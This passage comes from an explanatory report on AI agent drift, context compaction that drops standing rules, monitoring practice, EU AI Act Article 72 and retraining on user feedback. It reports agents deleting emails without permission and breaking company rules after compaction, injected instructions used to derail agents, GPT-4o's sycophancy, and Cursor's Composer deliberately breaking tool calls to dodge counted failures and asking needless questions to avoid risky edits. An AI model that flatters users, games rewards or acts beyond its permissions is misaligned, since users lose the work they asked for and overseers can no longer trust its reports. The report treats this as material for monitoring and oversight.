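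A negative *b* is weaker evidence than it looks, because when noise causes an unusually high reading, the next one tends to be lower even if nothing is pulling the model back. The conversations were also only about ten turns long, and in the shop and airline tests the models played the customer rather than the agent. Most importantly, drift can level off when the work is already bad. For example, a refund agent could stop drifting by the fifth message and still get half its answers wrong from then on.

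Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested language models on 100-turn dialogues in which the facts kept changing. In one, the model had to say how much stock a warehouse held as deliveries arrived. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions were no harder. When the model saw a correct summary of the current facts instead of the conversation, its accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

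The models were older or fairly small, so newer ones may take longer to drift. The summaries were always correct because a separate program produced them, whereas summaries that a model writes for itself can contain errors. But many businesses have a reliable record of the current facts. For example, a refund agent can look up an order again before each decision instead of relying on what it said about the order 30 messages earlier.

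Şenol also tested whether DDM, CUSUM, ADWIN and two similar methods could warn of the collapse without knowing the right answers. They monitored signs such as whether the model gave the same answer when asked again and whether its reasoning contradicted itself. None gave a reliable early warning across models. The model's reasoning stayed coherent because it started from the wrong facts, and its repeated answers became more alike. In the main set-up, each reading was an average over 20 turns, about as long as the collapse took. A single 100-turn conversation provided enough data to detect only very large drops.

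### Rules lost when the harness summarises

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original, and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*, and it can remove instructions that the agent had been following.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction to wait (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%).

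In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found almost the same rate with different models and rules. Seven models had to follow company rules, such as not sending email outside the company. None broke a rule while it was in their context. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of 189 runs. In a wider set of compacted runs, models broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it.

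Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue the work. The model GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summary, but in 53% when it continued from one written by DeepSeek. A team that tests only the model doing the work could therefore miss the cause. Compaction raised violations of ordinary company policies, such as a shop's 30-day refund limit, by 50 points. It raised violations of safety rules that models usually follow anyway, such as not revealing private data, by only 6 points.

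The tests in *Governance Decay* used very short summaries, and many of the summarising models in *Lost in Context Compaction* were small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer per summary (0.51) than GPT-5.4 (1.76) or GPT-5.3-Codex (2.73). Once a summary loses a rule, later summaries can't restore it, because each is based on the one before.

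Yet task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened more often. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A monitor that tracked task success would not have detected a problem. But scores can fall when the harness cuts more of the conversation. On *CompAct-Bench* (2026), where compaction usually keeps only 10% of the earlier text, agents completed 46.0% to 68.5% of tasks they had reliably solved without compaction.

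Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. They lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Corrections are often of the last two kinds, such as "run the tests before you commit" or "don't touch the payment code". So a correction typed into a session may disappear within hours, even if the agent followed it at first.

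The remedy needs no retraining. Chen copied the rule unchanged into the context after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and save any standing instructions in a separate list. The list kept over 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% for the summaries. With the list, the agent followed the instructions in 93–96% of tests. Just repeating an instruction is less reliable. In the email experiment, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was restated once after compaction.

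### Diagnosing drift and going back

In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (August 2026), El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues proposed using a small second model to find where an agent went off course and what damage this did. They tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of Gmail, Spotify and other services.

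A separate detector first supplies the step where the drift may have started. The second model then works as follows:

1. It checks whether that step fits the original task, then moves backwards one step at a time until it finds several in a row that do.
2. For each step that doesn't fit, it lists any changes the agent made, such as emails sent or files deleted.
3. It looks up the services involved and judges whether each change could be reversed.
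4. If the agent only read information, the system returns the conversation to a point before the drift and lets the agent try again. If the agent changed anything, the system sends a report to a person.

The researchers caused the drift by inserting an instruction to do a different task. In some tests the instruction appeared once, while in others it stayed somewhere, such as the mailbox, where the agent would meet it again on the second try and needed a warning to ignore it. Without recovery, the agents completed none of the 40 tasks.

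| Agent and cause of drift | No drift | Recovery by a small trained model | Recovery by a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instruction appears once | 35.3% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, instruction remains | 42.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction remains | 20.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The small model, IBM's Granite with about 2 billion parameters, recovered no tasks before training, so it needed training. Larger models did better in the same role without any training for it. With 40 tasks, one extra success adds 2.5 points, and the GPT-4o agent's score without drift differed by about 7 points between the two sets of tests. The table is therefore too noisy to compare recovery methods closely, but it does show that returning to an earlier point can rescue many runs.

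The method can erase part of a conversation, but it can't take back an email or a refund. El Hamraoui and colleagues left reversing such actions for future work and didn't test the method on tasks where the agent had taken any. They also told the method where the problem was suspected to have started, and finding that point may be the hardest part in real use. An inserted instruction causes a sudden change of task, but a refund agent that misreads a date continues the right task with the wrong facts, so the start of its error may be harder to find.

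### The parts of a workable monitor

No single measure covers all these problems, so a shop would need to combine several. It could start with *probes*, fixed inputs that it sends repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of possible next tokens. A change in the average probabilities suggests that the provider has changed the model or the system that runs it. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

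Chauvin and colleagues also ran these probes on 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace reported the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tried another inexpensive method on live services. Such probes show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at refunds. They also miss faults in the harness, like those in Claude Code.

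The shop therefore also needs fixed tasks that run through the whole agent, including some long enough to trigger compaction. Public trackers already run fixed coding tasks, but small daily samples can detect only large drops in performance. For a rule such as "don't refund without approval", the shop could check whether each compaction summary still contains it, which is much easier than inferring from the agent's later behaviour that the rule was lost.

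Outcome data, such as disputed refunds and decisions that staff overruled, are the most direct measure of what the shop cares about. DDM or CUSUM can monitor them, but the delay before the data arrive may matter more than the choice of method. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month handles the 180 in the earlier example in about half a day. If disputes take 30 days to arrive, DDM's alarm would still come a month late.

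People reading a random sample of traces can find mistakes sooner, including overly generous refunds that no customer will dispute. An LLM judge could read more traces, but its error rate may change when the agent changes. The shop can choose further traces for review by tracking what customers ask about. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a system that tracks what users ask about through structured descriptions of their requests instead of the requests themselves, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

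Staff should log the date of every change to the model, prompt, tools, summary settings and shop policy. They can then check whether a fall in performance followed a recent change, and update the baseline and the answer key when the policy changes.

The evidence for these parts is uneven. Researchers have tried model probes on live services but have tested statistical alarms mainly on older prediction tasks and failures they introduced themselves. None of the drift studies described here tests how well human trace review or a change log works, or whether the parts work better together. More measures could also mean more false alarms. If a shop tracks twelve independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal week, at least one will go off in about 46% of normal weeks.

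The log and the traces can help staff decide which alarms to act on. Suppose refund disputes rise in October while results on the probes and fixed tasks stay steady, and the log shows no changes. Staff would then have good reason to read October's traces before changing the prompt, and they might find that most of the disputes were about wardrobes.

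## What organisations monitor and what the law requires

A common complaint is that businesses using AI agents have no robust way to monitor drift. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mainly asked teams how they evaluate their agents, not whether anyone would notice if an agent got worse.

### Twenty teams and 86 systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of current practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with one in a pilot. They also ran a 47-question online survey, which drew 306 valid responses. Their main results use only the 86 responses that described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

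| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the agent without a benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Use models without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Have people check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Use an LLM judge | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Let the agent take at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Let it take fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |

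The 75% refers to 15 of the 20 interviewed teams, not to everyone surveyed. Those 15 teams rely on user feedback, monitoring in production and *A/B tests*, in which different users get different versions of the agent and the team compares the results. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from existing material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets.

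The teams had practical reasons for not using benchmarks. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. There was no public data to test it on, and the team took months to collect and label its own. The team learns of some mistakes only when an approval is delayed or money is lost. Another team supplies agents with different tools and local dialogue for each client, so no single benchmark would fit them all.

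An A/B test is a good way to choose between two prompts, but it can miss drift. If the provider changes the model that both versions use, both may get worse by the same amount, so the difference between them won't change. A team without a fixed set of test tasks would have to learn of the decline from its users or its production data.

Human checks could fill that gap. Someone who approves every refund will see more bad ones if the agent gets worse, but the shop will only notice a slow decline if it counts how often staff overrule the agent. Pan and colleagues' thirteen main findings don't cover whether teams keep such counts. The interviewed teams that used an LLM judge all combined it with human review. At some, experts review the cases where the judge has low confidence and a random sample of those where it has high confidence. The random sample is especially useful because it can reveal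 a judge that has become too generous, like the one that overestimated newer models on the Remote Labor Index.

Many of these teams also reduce the need for monitoring by limiting what the agent can do. Sixteen of the 20 use workflows whose steps people set in advance. One agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change anything itself. Limiting an agent to ten steps also helps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes ten independent steps about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for fifty.

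These limits may already be loosening. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the 99.9th-percentile length of a single Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes in late 2025 to over 45 minutes in early 2026. That is only the longest turn in a thousand, and coding agents have tests to check their work against, but a survey that closed in October 2025 can't show how long agents run now.

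Pan and colleagues studied teams whose agents had reached a pilot or production, and found many of them through their own professional networks. Teams whose agents failed might monitor less. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, supported the work with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Several of these companies sell AI services, though the finding that most teams have no benchmark does not promote those services.

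### Surveys of how many agents are in use

Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly ask whether companies have agents in production, and the results vary widely. Solozobov lists five figures, which depend on what each publisher counted as in production.

| Publisher | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 2026 | 57.3% |
| Forrester | 2025 | 24% |
| Deloitte | 2026 | 11% |
| MIT Project NANDA | 2025 | 5% |
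| Capgemini | 2025 | 2% (at scale) |

LangChain, whose survey had 1,340 respondents, makes software for building agents, so people who already build them were probably more likely to answer. Deloitte and Capgemini sell advice on adopting AI, which gives them a reason to publish on the subject and perhaps to find that companies need help. None of the five figures measures monitoring, since a company can have an agent in production for a year without checking whether it has changed.

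### Where the 37% gap comes from

Two other figures often come up in arguments about agents in real use. One is a "37% gap" between performance in the laboratory and in production, which appears in *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025). Mehta proposes scoring business agents on cost, speed, security and reliability as well as accuracy, and tested six agents on 300 tasks, but those tests did not measure the gap. Mehta credits the figure to an Amazon Web Services paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), though Mehta's reference list gives the wrong authors for it.

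Shu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of agents under a supervisor, on 30 tasks in each of three fields. One language model simulated the user, another simulated the results of the tool calls, and GPT-4o judged whether the agents had met every goal. This study didn't measure a gap between laboratory and production either.

| Field | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
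| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The 37 is almost certainly the difference in the first row, which compares two designs in the same simulation. It is the largest of three results and amounts to 11 tasks out of 30. The researchers wrote the grading criteria for the team and then reworded them for the single agent, which might have put the single agent at a disadvantage.

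Mehta's other results also need care. The paper reports that its combined score predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, but the score was compared with 15 experts' ratings of how ready the agents seemed for deployment. The paper also describes a drop in one agent's success over repeated runs, but the figure rose, from 70.3% of tasks in a single run to a 72.8% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The repeated runs used only 60 of the 300 tasks, and those 60 may have been easier.

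Studies have found gaps between scores and real performance. METR found a 24-point gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, and OWE-Bench found an 18-point gap between visible and hidden cases. Each result applies to particular models on particular work, so neither gap can simply be subtracted from other benchmark scores.

### Where the 95% comes from

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues for MIT's Project NANDA. Pan and colleagues describe the report as a study of economic viability based on business executives' views, and list its findings as preliminary. Solozobov's comparison gives the report's figure as the 5% that reached production.

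Concluding from 5% in production that 95% of pilots failed requires two further assumptions. The first is that everyone in the sample ran a pilot. If 100 companies look at a tool, 20 pilot it and five put it into production, then 95% of the companies haven't put it into production, but a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The second is that a pilot has failed if it isn't in production yet, even if it started only a month earlier. A pilot can also be useful by showing that a tool isn't worth the money.

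Even a reliable failure rate for pilot projects would be weak evidence about drift, because an agent that never gets past its pilot has little time to get worse in use.

### What NIST found missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports the results of three workshops and a review of 87 papers by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. More than 250 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations attended the workshops, which were held in April and May 2025.

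For the question of whether a system still works as intended, attendees named problems at almost every stage:

- **Baselines.** Teams may have no record of how well the system worked at the start, or no agreed size of fall that should trigger a review.
- **Correct answers.** Labels for real cases often arrive late, cost a lot, or don't exist.
- **Drift.** One attendee simply asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"
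- **Time.** Some declines show up only over months, so somebody has to keep comparable records for that long.

Attendees also said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. Companies are selling more and more monitoring tools, but one person asked whether anyone had assessed them. Others had trouble collecting logs from systems spread across many machines.

Logs may not be enough to reconstruct an agent's decision. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases in which an investigator has to reconstruct one decision, including who authorised it and under which policy. A test that checked only whether a trace existed overstated what the records could show in 75% of cases. Solozobov had removed or damaged some of the records on purpose, so this isn't an estimate of how often real companies' logs fall short. But a shop could easily record every refund its agent made without recording which version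 of the refund policy the agent had been given.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not count how many organisations have each problem. Together with the interviews, their report supports a narrower version of the complaint about drift. Teams with deployed agents do monitor them, and some notice regressions. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones could break its workflow. But the field lacks agreed baselines and proven methods. Nobody yet knows how many businesses would notice if their agent's error rate rose from 10% to 15%.

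### The duty in Article 72

The NIST report is research and doesn't oblige anyone to monitor AI systems. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for some of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the text as amended in July 2026. The duty applies to the *provider* of a *high-risk* system. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A business that only uses the system is a *deployer*.

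The provider must have a written plan and must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort must be proportionate to the risk.

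Article 72 doesn't set a measure of drift, a threshold or a frequency. A provider could rerun fixed tasks every day or read a few traces every quarter, and argue that either was proportionate. The European Commission was supposed to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

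The amendments also postponed the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The Commission gave delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the main reasons. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that providers facing the 2027 deadline will have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their obligations.

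Article 72 isn't among the postponed provisions, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, so the duty may already apply in law. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* describes the amended rules as in force with a grace period. But the postponed provisions include the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements a provider would monitor against, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

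Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A provider might replace the model twice a year and edit the prompt every week. If replacing the model counts, few agents will stay exempt for long. Otherwise, an agent could keep its exemption with a new model, even though the model largely determines what the agent does.

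### Whether an office agent is covered

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists examples of the fields in which use makes an AI system high-risk: biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that drafts emails, fills in spreadsheets and summarises meetings is probably not high-risk. An agent that handles refunds for kitchen appliances is also outside the listed fields.

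The same office agent could be covered if its provider offers it for sorting job applications. Coverage depends on the *intended purpose*, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A sales page that recommends the agent for ranking candidates could therefore matter more than its code. Even in a listed field, a provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document the reasons before putting the system on the market.

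General-purpose agents are harder to classify because customers can use them for things the provider never advertised. The Act partly addresses this. If customers can use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, and national authorities have good reason to think it breaks the rules, the authorities must work with the Commission's AI Office to evaluate it.

A business that builds an agent on a model it bought can also be a provider, because the definition includes putting a system into service for one's own use. A company that builds an agent to screen its own applicants could therefore have to write a monitoring plan, even if it never sells the agent.

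Providers of high-risk systems must also report *serious incidents*, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Slow drift might not produce any single event that qualifies. If an agent that screens applicants gradually starts rejecting more people over 50, each rejection looks ordinary, and the provider may find the pattern only by analysing months of decisions. The monitoring plan required by Article 72 is more useful than incident reporting for detecting such drift, provided that the plan includes this analysis.

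### The older duty on medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had similar duties for longer, under two EU regulations from 2017. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* calls monitoring after sale a core ongoing obligation under both. The EU published guidance on this monitoring in 2025, which IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises. A manufacturer should set out in its plan how it will actively collect data and which methods it will use to analyse them. It then uses the conclusions to inform the design, the risk assessment, the instructions for users and any corrective action.

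This is more specific than Article 72. A monitoring plan like this for a refund agent would specify the source (a random sample of 200 conversations a month), the method (two staff members judge each refund), and the action (if more than 15% are wrong, a person approves every refund until someone finds the cause). It would also include who updates the prompt and the tests afterwards.

But guidance on what manufacturers should do doesn't show that they do it, or that patients are safer as a result. The 2025 guidance, which came eight years after the regulations, aims to make practice consistent across the EU, which suggests that practice had varied. Medical devices are therefore a better example of how to write a monitoring duty than of how well one works. A device also has a narrow purpose, and its manufacturer usually controls the design, whereas an agent's provider may depend on a model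 that another company can change.

Some products will fall under both sets of rules. The maker of a medical device that contains high-risk AI can add the AI monitoring to its existing plan, as long as the protection is equivalent. Under the AI Act, the maker has to report only incidents that involve fundamental rights.

### The case against heavier monitoring

Most of the cost of monitoring may be people's time. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that running even the best models was cheap compared with paying experts. Suppose a shop has 10,000 refund conversations a month and a person needs five minutes to judge one. Reading them all would take 833 hours, or about five full-time staff, and the agent would hardly be worth having. Reading a random 200 would take about 17 hours. If the true error rate were 10%, the estimate from that sample would have a margin of error of about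 4 percentage points. The shop would probably notice if the error rate doubled to 20%, but not if it rose to 12%.

For many agents, monitoring that misses small increases in mistakes is good enough. A rise from 10% to 12% in minor, reversible mistakes may cost less than detecting it would. Attendees at the NIST workshops warned that companies may skip monitoring altogether if it is too expensive, so a demanding standard could leave some agents less closely watched than a modest one would. They also warned that teams might track whatever is easy to measure. Customer ratings, for example, are easy to collect but would miss most refunds that were too generous.

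Traces also create a privacy risk. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. A full trace of such an agent contains a second copy of that data, which more people can read. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can still identify the person it worked for. Privacy rules hindered Anthropic's search for the serving faults of 2025.

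Rao and colleagues cite research on a trade-off between privacy and detail. A monthly count of refunds by product reveals little about any customer, but it can't show that the agent misread a delivery date. A shop could keep the counts for years and delete full traces after a few weeks, except those that staff have flagged. It then couldn't check the deleted traces for a fault that nobody had thought of at the time.

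Assigning responsibility is the hardest problem, because nobody sees the whole system. When a shop's agent handles a refund, the company that runs the model usually can't tell whether the refund was right, while the shop can find out but may not know that the model has changed. A software supplier between them may control the prompt without knowing either. Attendees at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked who should monitor agents and who should fix the problems found. Even Anthropic, which makes both Claude Code and the model inside it, took weeks to find the causes of the 2026 regressions.

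Under the AI Act, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the Office has 30 days to respond. A shop whose refund agent suddenly gets worse can't use this procedure, which is only for regulators. It would need either a contract that obliges its suppliers to announce changes to the model and the prompt, or its own tests to detect them.

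## Retraining on feedback from users

A company can try to correct its model's mistakes by retraining it on what users say and do. OpenAI has done this with a chatbot, Cursor with coding models, and Airbnb with an assistant for its support staff. Retraining can fail because the model learns the wrong lesson from the feedback, or because changing the weights to improve one skill damages another. Only the second problem counts against retraining itself, since a wrong lesson would also do harm in a prompt or a stored note.

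### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

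OpenAI trains these updates partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

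Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest reply leads by:

lead = (1 − w) × (0.8 − 0.6) − w × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 − 0.6w

When *w* is above one third, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main signal still prefers the honest one.

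The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that any of them may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI didn't report a test that removed one change at a time, as Anthropic later did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt.

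OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the product. The result was weak evidence, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them.

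Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers rather than a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Editing the prompt was faster even though the fault was in the weights, but it only partly fixed the problem. The rollback also undid whatever the update had improved.

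OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously and to announce small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For example, a user who gets a flattering reply may press thumbs-up within seconds and regret following its advice a month later.

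### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trained its models on live use, starting with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Cursor's owner later renamed the editor Grok Build, in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, then:

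expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each round of training works like this:

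1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench.
4. If there is no significant decline, it releases the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the version being trained. With older data, training can more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

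Cursor doesn't disclose the full reward function, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor reports no margins of error.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards without helping users. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure wouldn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

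Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the resulting drop in edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

The arithmetic for Tab suggests why this happened. Tab's designers gave it a reward of 0 for doing nothing because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But a Composer user has asked for work to be done. If a difficult edit has a negative expected reward and a question earns 0, Composer is better rewarded for asking a question, even when the request is clear. Avoiding the riskiest edits could also raise the share of edits that users keep, so Cursor has to track how often Composer edits as well.

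Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because users who are trying to get something done will notice them. That is plausible for code, which users can run, but it was less true of ChatGPT, where many users liked the flattery.

For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used more precise feedback. One wrong tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for the whole task, so Cursor inserted a written hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trained the model to move towards those probabilities on that turn without the hint. This is similar to structured feedback, except that training changes the model's weights to include the correction.

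### Airbnb's support staff

Airbnb gets detailed feedback from people who know what the answer should have been. When a customer writes in, its system finds relevant documents and suggests two replies to a member of the support staff. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, staff recorded four things about these suggestions as part of their ordinary work:

- **Preference:** which reply was better, and by how much.
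- **Adoption:** whether they used it, and why or why not.
- **Relevance:** whether the documents behind it were useful.
- **Missing knowledge:** which policy or other information the system should have found.

People and a language model then checked these records against what the staff had told the customer. This check could catch, for example, a staff member who had marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant but followed it in their reply.

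In the pilot, 40 staff answered US customers through a message service that allowed them hours to reply. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day. Airbnb used these cases to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Updating the models used to take three months because Airbnb annotated old cases separately. The new process cut this to weeks.

| Measure | Before | Retrained on old cases | Retrained on live cases |
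|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Staff also adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions than before. In direct comparisons, they preferred the retrained model's reply 60% of the time and the original's 33%.

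Retraining on old cases already produced about half or more of each gain in the table. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which may have favoured the models trained on them. When Zhao and colleagues turned off a filter that removed doubtful annotations, both document scores were the same as after retraining on old cases. Apart from faster updates, the benefit of live annotation may therefore come largely from checking the data carefully.

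The pilot also produced a mild version of OpenAI's problem. When the researchers trained the reply model on replies that staff had clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they used only the preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citation accuracy rose to 0.137. People can like a reply that they wouldn't send to a customer, so it is useful to check their preferences against the replies they sent.

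The median times for the four steps of collecting this feedback add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for 11 cases. Airbnb says the staff remained about as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate, but the pilot was short, and Airbnb expects that people could tire of the extra work. Most of the annotation can wait until the customer has an answer, except for records of missing knowledge, which agreed with the reviewers' checks 76.5% of the time when staff made them during the case and 63.9% when they made them afterwards.

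### Wrong lessons and lost skills

OpenAI's and Cursor's failures seem to have come mainly from the training signal, because the models learned the behaviour that the reward favoured. But neither company compared a good signal with a poor one under otherwise equal conditions. Kongsilp (2026) came closer in *Learning through Discernment*, mainly by varying the judge that decided which attempts were successes. Small language models did 30 tasks a day and retrained every night on the attempts that the judge had accepted.

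In a simulated online shop, models retrained on feedback from a judge that knew the true outcome raised their average score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. One such run lasted a year, and its score stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Hundreds of successive weight changes therefore did no obvious harm when the feedback was correct, although the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. When the models judged their own work, their average score rose to 55 after one week and fell to 27 after two.

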